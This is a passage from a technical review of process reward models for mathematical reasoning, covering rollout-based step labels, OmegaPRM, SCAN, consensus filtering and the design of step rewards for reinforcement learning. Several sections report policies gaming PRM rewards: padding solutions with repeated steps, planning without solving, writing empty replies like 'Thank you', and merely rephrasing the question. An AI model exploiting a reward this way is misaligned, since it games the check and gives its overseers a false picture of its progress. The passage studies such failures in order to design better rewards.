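| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% |

At K = 64, hardly any sound step with a 10% success rate is labelled incorrect, but nearly every false step that the completer can repair 5% of the time is labelled correct. With unlimited sampling, only steps from which success is impossible would be labelled incorrect. This fits a check by Wang and colleagues, who labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at K = 4. As K rose further, that agreement fell, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

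The errors also accumulate along a solution. Many pipelines use only the steps up to the first one labelled wrong. Suppose a solution has 12 sound steps before its first mistake and the completer's success rate is 30% throughout. Each sound step has only a 6% chance of a false "wrong" label, but the chance that at least one of the 12 gets such a label is 51%, so the recorded position of the first mistake would be too early about half the time.

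GSM8K is also an easy test for labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with human labels on steps from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The larger general-purpose models did no better than the small mathematical ones, so using a stronger completer doesn't reliably improve the labels.

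A hard label discards information that would help to spot its errors. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the unknown success rate of a step as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If the distribution before sampling is Beta(a, b), after k successes in K continuations it is Beta(a + k, b + K − k). With a uniform starting distribution, one success in eight continuations gives an expected success rate of 0.2, while eight in eight give 0.9. Both steps have the hard label 1, but the step with one success is much more likely to be a mistake.

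### OmegaPRM

The usual labelling method samples continuations after every step, although a PRM can learn from just the steps up to a solution's first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to look for that mistake.

The search starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples eight continuations from its midpoint. If at least one succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and looks for the mistake in the second half. If all fail, it looks in the first half. It repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

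Binary search can find the first mistake in a 16-step solution by evaluating 4 partial solutions with 32 continuations in total. If the first mistake is in step 13, continuations from the end of step 8 succeed, which leaves steps 9 to 16. Continuations from the end of step 12 also succeed, which leaves steps 13 to 16. Continuations from the ends of steps 14 and 13 fail, which identifies step 13. Labelling every step would take 15 partial solutions and 120 continuations, since the complete solution is already known to be wrong. Labelling the steps in order and stopping at the first one where all continuations fail takes fewer evaluations. If the mistake is equally likely to be in any step, this method evaluates 8.4 partial solutions on average, so binary search saves about half of the evaluations.

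Binary search is valid only if the hard labels are all 1 before the mistake and all 0 after it. At least one sampled continuation must succeed from every tested point before the mistake, and none may succeed from any tested point after it. Luo and colleagues assume there are no false positives or negatives, but the previous arithmetic shows that this is optimistic. If all eight continuations from the end of step 8 fail by chance, the search moves to the first half and never tests the half that contains the mistake.

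Even so, binary search is less prone to this error than checking the steps in order, because it tests fewer sound steps. In the example it tests only two, steps 8 and 12. With a success rate of 30%, the chance that at least one of them falsely fails is 11%, compared with 51% for the 12 sound steps that the step-by-step method tests before it reaches the mistake.

To reduce false labels, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 attempts at each question and dropped the questions that the model always or never solved. But a question with a 3% success rate has a 62% chance of passing this filter, and a sound step that leaves the rate at 3% would still get a "wrong" label 78% of the time.

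OmegaPRM also keeps its continuations. Each failed continuation is a new solution with a mistake in it somewhere, so the algorithm can search it next. All the continuations for one question form a tree, in which a node is a partial solution s with its estimated value and a branch is a step or group of steps. To choose the next continuation r to search, the algorithm adds a bonus for rarely visited nodes to the score

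$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\hat V(s)} \times 0.9^{\,\text{length}(r)/500},$$

where the length is in tokens. A failed 500-token continuation scores 0.84 if it started from a partial solution with an estimated value of 0.9, but only 0.48 if that value was 0.1. The search therefore favours short failures from promising positions, where the model made a mistake it usually avoids.

Luo and colleagues ran up to 100 searches on each of 12,000 MATH training problems. They report that the same compute produced 200,000 training examples with step-by-step labelling and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM examples. Binary search alone cuts the number of evaluations about fourfold on a 16-step solution, so most of the 75-fold difference must come from reusing continuations and from how the examples are counted. Examples from one tree also share most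 of their text, so the larger set contains less than 75 times as much information.

The paper's headline result is that a version of Gemini Pro rose from 51% on MATH500 with one attempt to 69.4% with a vote among 64 attempts weighted by the PRM's scores. Most of that rise comes from voting.

| Method, with 64 attempts | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
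|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.2% | 54.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Weighted by a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data | 67.2% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| Weighted by a PRM trained on step-by-step labels from Gemini | 67.2% | 55.2% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Weighted by a PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Weighted by a PRM trained on OmegaPRM data | 69.4% | 58.2% | 93.6% | 92.2% |

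The PRM adds 2.2 points to the plain vote for Gemini Pro on MATH500, or 11 of the 500 problems. OmegaPRM data gives the best result in all four columns, which is better evidence than any single gap. Since the PRM trained on this data had far more examples than the others, the comparison supports the method as a whole but is weak evidence about the quality of each label.

Luo and colleagues found that the type of label mattered. On a small test set of steps, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. This conflicts with the Math-Shepherd result, and later work suggests that the best label type depends on where the step is in the solution.

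### Cleaner and cheaper labels

SCAN, discussed in the previous section, saves compute by running step-by-step rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Ding and colleagues first sampled 64 or 128 solutions to each question and used the success rate to measure how well the model's ability matched the question. On questions with a high success rate, they added the solutions with correct answers to the training set with every step marked correct. At eight continuations per step, this avoids 80 continuations for a ten-step solution. For solutions with wrong answers, the rollouts ended at the first step where all eight continuations failed.

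Ding and colleagues combined hard and soft labels. Completers sometimes repair a recent mistake, so the steps just before the first one from which every rollout fails may also be wrong. The researchers gave the two steps before that point soft labels, corrected for the completer's success rate on the question, and gave earlier steps hard labels. In their tests, this worked better than using only soft or only hard labels.

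Ding and colleagues estimated the effect on label noise with ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first mistake. The share of noisy samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for labels from Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% for labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of this improvement presumably comes from leaving out questions that the completer finds hard. The basic dataset has 101,000 samples, all from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and took 174 GPU-hours. They estimated that their method uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. They decided against a tree search like OmegaPRM's because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes the searches hard to run in parallel. Counting continuations therefore overstates how much a tree search saves in practice.

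Xie and colleagues address false "correct" labels more directly. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under evaluation. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the factoring example, the continuation that corrected the slip would therefore count as a failure. The PRM then trains on these labels for several rounds. After each round, its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set threshold.

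ProcessBench also tests whether the finished PRMs can find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. All the PRMs below started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. The last two columns show results for choosing one of eight answers. The two papers used different problems and answer-writing models, so results in those columns are comparable only within a paper.

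| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRM's choice from 8 | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: plain hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Xie and colleagues: with the judge | 44.3 | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| Xie and colleagues: with the judge and relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| SCAN, 101,000 samples | 56.8 | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| SCAN, 197,000 samples from three models | 59.1 | 70.1% | 68.7% |
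| PRM800K (human labels) | 56.5 | 69.3% | 68.7% |

Both methods greatly improve the detection of mistakes, bringing it to about the level of human labels. They improve answer selection much less. A PRM trained on plain hard labels chose answers less accurately than a majority vote, and the full method of Xie and colleagues only matched the vote. SCAN helped more when a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the answers. With the larger dataset, accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 53.2% for the vote.

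The average F1 also obscures a weakness on hard problems. On the Olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the larger SCAN dataset marks only 47.8% of the sound solutions as correct, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on PRM800K. It finds more of the real mistakes, which offsets this weakness in the F1. Completers that often fail after sound steps would be expected to cause such false alarms.

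SCAN never checks the steps of a solution that reaches the right answer, so it cannot catch faulty reasoning there. Correcting labels with a judge can work better than using rollouts alone. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on labels that rollouts and a large judge model agreed on, scores 73.5 on ProcessBench.

Some PRMs are meant to predict the success rate itself and not whether a step is correct. For these value-based verifiers, the main problem is the sampling error of eight continuations. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, reduce it without any new sampling by mixing in the estimate for the following partial solution s′:

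$$\hat V_{\text{mix}}(s) = c\,\hat V(s) + (1-c)\,\hat V(s').$$

The mixture is still right on average, because the value before a step equals the average value after it over all the steps the model might take. This requires the model that wrote the step to be the one whose success rate is being estimated. The variance is

$$c^2\,\frac{V(s)(1-V(s))}{K} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V(s')(1-V(s'))]}{K} + \mathrm{Var}[V(s')]\right).$$

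The term Var[V(s′)] reflects the method's drawback. If the next step can change the value a lot, its estimate is less informative about the value before it. With c = 0.9, the value after step 1 of the divisor solution would be estimated at 0.45 instead of 0.4 because step 2 happened to be good. Sun and colleagues choose c separately for each step and leave the estimate unchanged if they expect no benefit from mixing. In their simulation, eight continuations with mixing are about as accurate as ten without it.

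The benefit to the verifier was less consistent. When verifiers chose among 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem, mixing raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% for one based on DeepSeek-Math and left it at 29.0% for one based on Qwen2.5-Math. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 40.4%. Most of the remaining gap therefore has causes other than the sampling error that this method removes.

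### Preference pairs from the same continuations

Continuations can also be used to train the policy without a PRM. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of texts that follow the same input, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. For mathematics, the simplest pair is a correct and an incorrect response, but DPO then penalises every step of the incorrect one, including the sound steps.

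Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, use rollouts to find the "first pit" in each incorrect response, which is the first step from which all K = 4 continuations fail. They then build a preference pair for DPO. The input is the problem plus the steps before the pit, the rejected text is the pit alone, and the chosen text is a complete successful continuation from the point just before it. If the divisor solution went wrong at the factoring step, DPO would reject only that line, without penalizing the useful reduction to divisors of 60.

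With DeepSeek-Math-7B, these pairs gave 78.5% on GSM8K and 37.7% on MATH, compared with 74.8% and 34.9% for pairs of whole responses. Rejecting the pit and everything after it gave 75.9% and 36.8%, so rejecting only the pit accounted for much of the gain.

Noise in the hard label seems to do less damage here than in a PRM. Hwang and colleagues raised K from 4 to 32 for Mistral-7B on MATH, which moved the average pit from step 1.9 to step 3.1, as expected when more steps get a lucky success. Accuracy did not improve, going from 17.5% to 17.1%. Their explanation is that a sound step can still be worth avoiding if the model rarely succeeds from it.

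Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, connect such pairs to reinforcement learning. They prove that if both texts in a pair continue the same partial solution, and the chosen step is sampled with a probability that depends on how far its advantage exceeds that of the rejected step, then DPO has the same optimum as maximising

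$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\, e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\Big].$$

Here s_i is the partial solution before step a_i, and A is the step advantage. The objective trains the model to imitate its own steps, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. The constant β controls how steeply the weight rises with the advantage.

Their experiments use a simpler recipe. For each problem, they take eight incorrect responses, estimate the value after every step, and cut each response off after the first step with the lowest value. The shortened response is the rejected text, and a complete correct solution is the chosen text. The two texts need not share an opening, so the theorem describes this recipe only approximately.

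On GSM8K and MATH, the recipe matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions matched supervised fine-tuning on twice as many, and DPO on whole-response pairs did not beat supervised fine-tuning. The factor of eight excludes the continuations needed to find each cut, so it measures savings in data, not compute.

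## What the labels measure: future success, correctness or progress

A step's label can describe its correctness, the value after it, or its step advantage, also called progress. Correctness depends only on the text up to that point, while value and step advantage also depend on the completer. Rollouts estimate value and step advantage, and provide only indirect evidence of correctness.

The table shows how future success, correctness and progress can conflict, using possible steps in the divisor problem with invented values. The fourth row uses a much stronger completer than the other rows.

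| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to list all 24 divisors of 360 and test each | Yes | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Reduce to divisors of 60, then say there are ten of them | No | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Factor 60 as 2² × 3 × 5 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Factor 60 as 2³ × 3 × 5, strong completer | No | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

Listing the divisors is a valid plan, but a model that tends to miss one will succeed less often after choosing this plan. The second step contains a false count but still makes progress, because the reduction is useful and most continuations redo the count. The correct factorisation has a higher value than that step but makes no progress. In the last row, the completer corrects the wrong factorisation in 19 of 20 continuations, so the wrong step has a value of 0.95 and would almost certainly get the hard label "correct".

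*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes correctness as a judgement about the steps already taken and value as a forecast. It cites DuaShepherd, a reward model with separate outputs for correctness and value, which performed better than a model of value alone.

### The Qwen team's comparison of label sources

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports the most thorough test of rollout labels as measures of correctness. The team took about 500,000 problems and had Qwen models of 7 and 72 billion parameters write six to eight solutions to each. A completer the same size as the model that wrote the solution then generated K = 8 continuations from each step. The team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on the hard or soft labels, leaving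 out all steps after the first one labelled wrong.

Both PRMs scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, while a PRM trained on PRM800K, a much smaller human-labelled dataset, scored 56.5. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote when choosing one of eight answers.

To test whether the labels were the cause, the researchers labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once using rollouts and once using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that judged each step directly. They also trained PRMs on PRM800K and on the public Math-Shepherd data. The best-of-8 column shows the average over seven benchmarks, with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

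| Labels | Samples | F1, GSM8K part | F1, Omni-MATH part | F1, average of four parts | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote of 8 | – | – | – | – | 66.2% |

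The cleanest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, because only the labels differ. Rollout labels were better on easy grade-school problems and much worse on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. We would expect this if completers often fail after sound steps on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, another hard part of ProcessBench, the rollout-trained PRM accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the judge-trained one accepted 97.1%. The rollout-trained PRM was not simply stricter, because it also located fewer of the real errors, 12.7% against 24.7%.

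Under best-of-8 selection, the Qwen rollout labels rank first and the human labels last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-8 grades only the answer, so a PRM loses accuracy by rejecting such a solution and gains accuracy by overlooking the fault. When people checked Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct responses with correct answers, they found faulty reasoning more often on harder problems.

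Rollout labels are especially likely to miss a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer, because the solution recovered from the mistake and some continuations probably will too. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data identified the error in 3.8% of them, and one trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%, averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

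This explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weak evidence. Best-of-8 accuracy differs by only one point between rollout and human labels, and about 70% of that gap comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9% and 37.1%. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes between these PRMs, while ProcessBench separates them by 16 points.

The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and the team's final PRM of the same size were almost equally good at choosing answers, reaching 68.9% and 69.3% in best-of-8 selection. But the PRM scored about twice as high on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors (78.3 versus 38.9).

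### The zero threshold and consensus filtering

Hard labels mark a step as wrong only when its estimated value is zero. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose.

The earlier arithmetic on hard labels suggests why. A sound step with a 30% success rate passes the usual rule, which requires one success, 94% of the time, but it would pass a rule requiring four only 19% of the time. Stricter rules also catch more mistakes. If the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time, requiring two successes instead of one cuts the chance of a "correct" label from 34% to 6%. In the Qwen data, the harm from extra false alarms evidently outweighed the benefit of catching more mistakes.

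To deal with noisy labels, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filtering left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed.

Agreement is informative because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose there are ten possible verdicts on a solution, each source picks the right one 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and evenly spread. They would agree on 38% of solutions, and 95% of those shared verdicts would be right. Real errors are less independent because completers and judges both fail on hard problems, so the gain must be smaller. The filter probably also removes many hard problems, where a PRM most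 needs training.

Filtering reduced the 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but after filtering, hard labels were substantially better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to learn to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, and that noise had hidden this effect before filtering. They assume that the PRM should judge correctness. If it is meant to predict success rates instead, a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step may be accurate.

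The final 7-billion-parameter PRM chose the right answer 67.6% of the time in best-of-8 selection, 1.4 points above the majority vote. It also found errors better than the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data. The PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge scored 61.2 when prompted directly.

### Scoring a finished solution

Choosing among complete solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one score, and the right way to combine them depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum is also reasonable, since one incorrect step invalidates a proof.

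Neither the minimum nor the product works for values. The divisor solution has values of 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 after its four steps. The minimum, 0.4, reflects how hard the problem was before the model had done anything useful. The product is 0.32, and each further restatement at the start would multiply it by another 0.4. The last value, 1.0, already reflects the whole solution.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the last step's score works best for several PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and minimum of the step scores work better for those trained on human or judge labels. Their main comparison used the product for every PRM, which put rollout labels at a disadvantage in best-of-8 selection. But the last step's score only predicts whether the final answer is right, so a PRM used this way serves as an outcome reward model.

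Some process reward models (PRMs) tend to score mainly the final answer, even when the scores for all steps count. For four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so the answer largely determined which response was chosen.

### Rollout labels against the alternatives of 2026

Research from 2026 supports both Qwen findings. Rollout labels still do badly in error-detection tests, and the choice of labels still makes little difference to answer selection.

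*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares rollout labels with labels based on how strongly a step is associated with the correct answer. The average ProcessBench F1 was 27.7 with rollout labels and 34.6 with the association-based labels. The scores on the MATH part were close, at 38.8 and 39.6, so most of the gain came from the other parts.

Training on final answers alone can also produce a moderately good error detector. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on outcome labels. A step counts as correct if the change in the model's score over that step is above a threshold, so this test for errors measures progress. The average F1 was 44.9 after training on mathematical data and 23.7 after training on a different dataset. The first figure is slightly higher than that of a model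 trained on the Qwen team's 860,000 rollout-labelled samples, though the underlying models differ.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much higher score. Its PRM, based on a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before judging each step and the final answer. Training rewards only the judgment of the final answer. Trained on 3,200 solutions without step labels, the model scored 85.2, close to the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini acting as a judge. Reasoning before judging probably explains much of its lead over the older PRMs, which give a score immediately. Even so, the result removes one argument for rollout labels, that they are the only practical way to learn about steps from final answers.

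Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a PRM without any labels. They insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks into several solutions at once, measure the probability a language model assigns to each arrangement, and train the PRM to favour the probable ones. This PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench. They also compared it with nine other reward models in best-of-8 selection on three benchmarks, using the last-step score. All ten had accuracies between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 60.4% and the Qwen team's consensus-filtered one 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5.

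The scoring rule may also explain some of the poor selection results in the previous section. Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores of each solution, which is a poor summary of values, and their PRM with plain rollout labels fell well below the majority vote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy, since answer selection and error detection measure different properties.

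### Why reinforcement learning may want values

A poor error detector can still be useful for training a policy, because the policy gradient depends on step advantages under the current policy, not on correctness. If that policy repairs a wrong factorisation 95% of the time, the mistake lowers expected reward very little. Labelling the step "wrong" would be mathematically correct but would give a misleading estimate of the gradient.

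In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should not primarily measure correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, and penalising those steps could keep it from finding one.

This defence applies only to values under the policy in training, and it assumes that only the final answer matters. A student reading the solution, or a mathematician who wants a proof, needs the intermediate steps to be right.

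### Sums, differences and minimums of step scores

A score that is useful as a label can be harmful as a reward. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, so if each step's reward is its value, a solution can collect more reward by adding steps that make no progress. The divisor solution receives 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.2. Repeating the factorisation on five more lines adds 4.5. A solution that restates the question ten times and never answers it receives 4.0, more than the original correct solution.

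*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that PRM rewards led policies to exploit this loophole by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposes two remedies, which can be combined. "Clip" caps step rewards, and "Delta" bases them on the difference between neighbouring scores. Under Delta, the last step receives only the final-answer reward.

Differences remove the incentive to add steps because the intermediate values cancel. Let v₀ be the value of the prompt and v_i the value after step i. If each step's reward is the change in value, the total from step t to the last step T is

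$$\sum_{i=t}^{T}(v_i-v_{i-1}) = v_T - v_{t-1}.$$

The total for the divisor solution stays at 0.6 no matter how many restatements the model adds. When the final answer is graded, v_T equals the final reward R, so adding these differences to the usual reward does not change which policy is best.

Because of the same cancellation, if the algorithm adds up rewards from each step onwards, step t gets R − v_{t−1}, which includes credit for later steps. The opening restatement in the divisor solution therefore gets 0.6, the same as under whole-response credit, even though its own advantage is zero. To credit a step with only its own contribution, the algorithm must weight it by v_t − v_{t−1} without adding later rewards.

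*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards changes in average accuracy between neighbouring steps, but reports that most steps get no reward because progress often needs several steps to show. Its method therefore gives a step discounted credit for the next significant change, if that change comes within a limited number of steps. More steps then receive a reward, but several steps can be credited for the same improvement, so the rewards no longer add up to the total change in average accuracy.

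Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, their credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the method uses a smooth version that weights the scores, with most of the weight on the lowest ones. Adding steps can no longer increase the total without limit.

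They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight responses to each prompt. The table gives the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five benchmarks.

| Reward, minimum form where it uses a PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final-answer check only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
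| PRM only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Summing the PRM's step scores made training collapse at update 25, and by update 80 accuracy was around 30%, below the starting model's. The sum encouraged introductory planning, which the PRM rated highly, and discouraged calculations, where errors occur, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Summing does not always fail this badly. Math-Shepherd's PPO run also rewarded every step and improved accuracy.

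The minimum form with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates as the final-answer check to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The combined reward also gave the highest final average for all three models. The largest gain, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is fragile because 90% of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

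Using the minimum only delayed when the policy began to exploit the PRM. With PRM rewards alone, true accuracy fell sharply starting at update 270, while the PRM's reward rose. The policy had learned to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", which contain no wrong step.

The PRM in these experiments was trained on human labels from PRM800K, so its scores measured correctness. With rollout values, the minimum would often be the value at the start of a hard problem, so a correct solution would get little credit for overcoming that difficulty. The experiments are good evidence against summing step scores, but they do not show that taking the minimum works well with rollout labels.

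The minimum does not protect every PRM trained on correctness, either. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the same reward code with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates. The same model finished training without collapsing when they used their unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored about four points higher, averaged over three benchmarks, after training with the unsupervised PRM than with final-answer checks. A PRM's accuracy at locating errors therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave as a reward, though Gadetsky and colleagues did not test rollout labels in this role.

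### Progress under a prover policy

*Rewarding Progress* is the main attempt to use step advantages as a PRM's output. Setlur and colleagues introduce the idea through beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. In their example, one partial solution has a value of 0.60, and its next steps lead to values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Another has a value of 0.30, and its next steps lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25.

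A search that keeps the two steps with the highest values chooses those at 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first partial solution. It keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, to 0.55, and drops one that raised it by 0.20, to 0.50. This is the right choice if the search has to stop there. The argument for keeping the other step is that a search with several steps left benefits from having a second partial solution to extend, particularly one that is improving.

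Their other proposal is to measure progress under a separate completer, which they call the prover policy μ. The reward for step a from partial solution s combines the usual value under the trained policy π with the step advantage under the prover:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value after the step, and α sets the weight of the progress measured with the prover. This term counts only the current step's progress, not that of later steps, so it does not cancel over the solution. By design, it pushes the policy towards steps that help the prover, including good steps in responses that end in a wrong answer.

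The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak, for the same reason as the completers discussed earlier. For the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, Setlur and colleagues compare a step that correctly eliminates y with the false inference that 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover recovers from the false inference and still finds x = 1, y = 7, so neither step changes its chance of success. A more suitable prover succeeds only after the correct step.

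Their theorem makes this more precise. For a small update with exact values, the improvement in the policy is at least roughly proportional to the average over partial solutions of

$$\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The variance is large if the prover's chance of success differs widely across the steps that the policy is likely to take. The other term is negative if steps that raise the prover's chance of success tend to lower the policy's. The expression does not require the prover to be better than the policy at solving problems, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one.

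The policy itself, given several attempts, is a convenient prover. If it makes N attempts from a partial solution and a perfect grader picks out any correct one, its value is 1 − (1 − V)^N, where V is its chance of success in one attempt. Extra attempts help most to distinguish steps on hard problems, where V is low. For example, if two possible steps lead to values of 0.05 and 0.15 under the policy, the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.29 with four attempts, then shrinks to 0.19 with 32. For values of 0.3 and 0.6, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.21 with four attempts and practically disappears with 32.

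This is the same formula as the average hard label from the previous section, with N in place of K. A PRM trained on hard labels from four continuations in effect estimates values under a best-of-4 prover. The difference between its scores for neighbouring steps would then estimate progress under that prover, although researchers usually treat the scores as judgements of correctness.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To train the PRMs, they sampled 20 continuations from each partial solution. With a small sampling budget, covering more solutions worked better than running more continuations from each partial solution. With a larger budget, the reverse was true.

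Beam search with the progress term was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. It was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient according to the abstract, but 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest according to the body of the paper. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three models were used as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model improved more with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

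In reinforcement learning, the progress term raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies. Training with it reached the outcome-only run's accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even though the policies overtook it early in training. The trained 2-billion-parameter policy was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts, which supports the claim that progress rewards encourage exploration.

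The sixfold saving doesn't include the compute used to generate the labels. Sampling 20 continuations from each of more than 300,000 partial solutions produces over 6 million continuations for each base policy. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 responses. Continuations are shorter than full responses and the PRM can be reused, but for a single run the labels probably took far more compute than the training they accelerated.

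When the reward was the value under a strong prover instead of the advantage, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover succeeds just as often after a rephrasing and the value stays high. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose a good prover as the policy changes remains an open problem.

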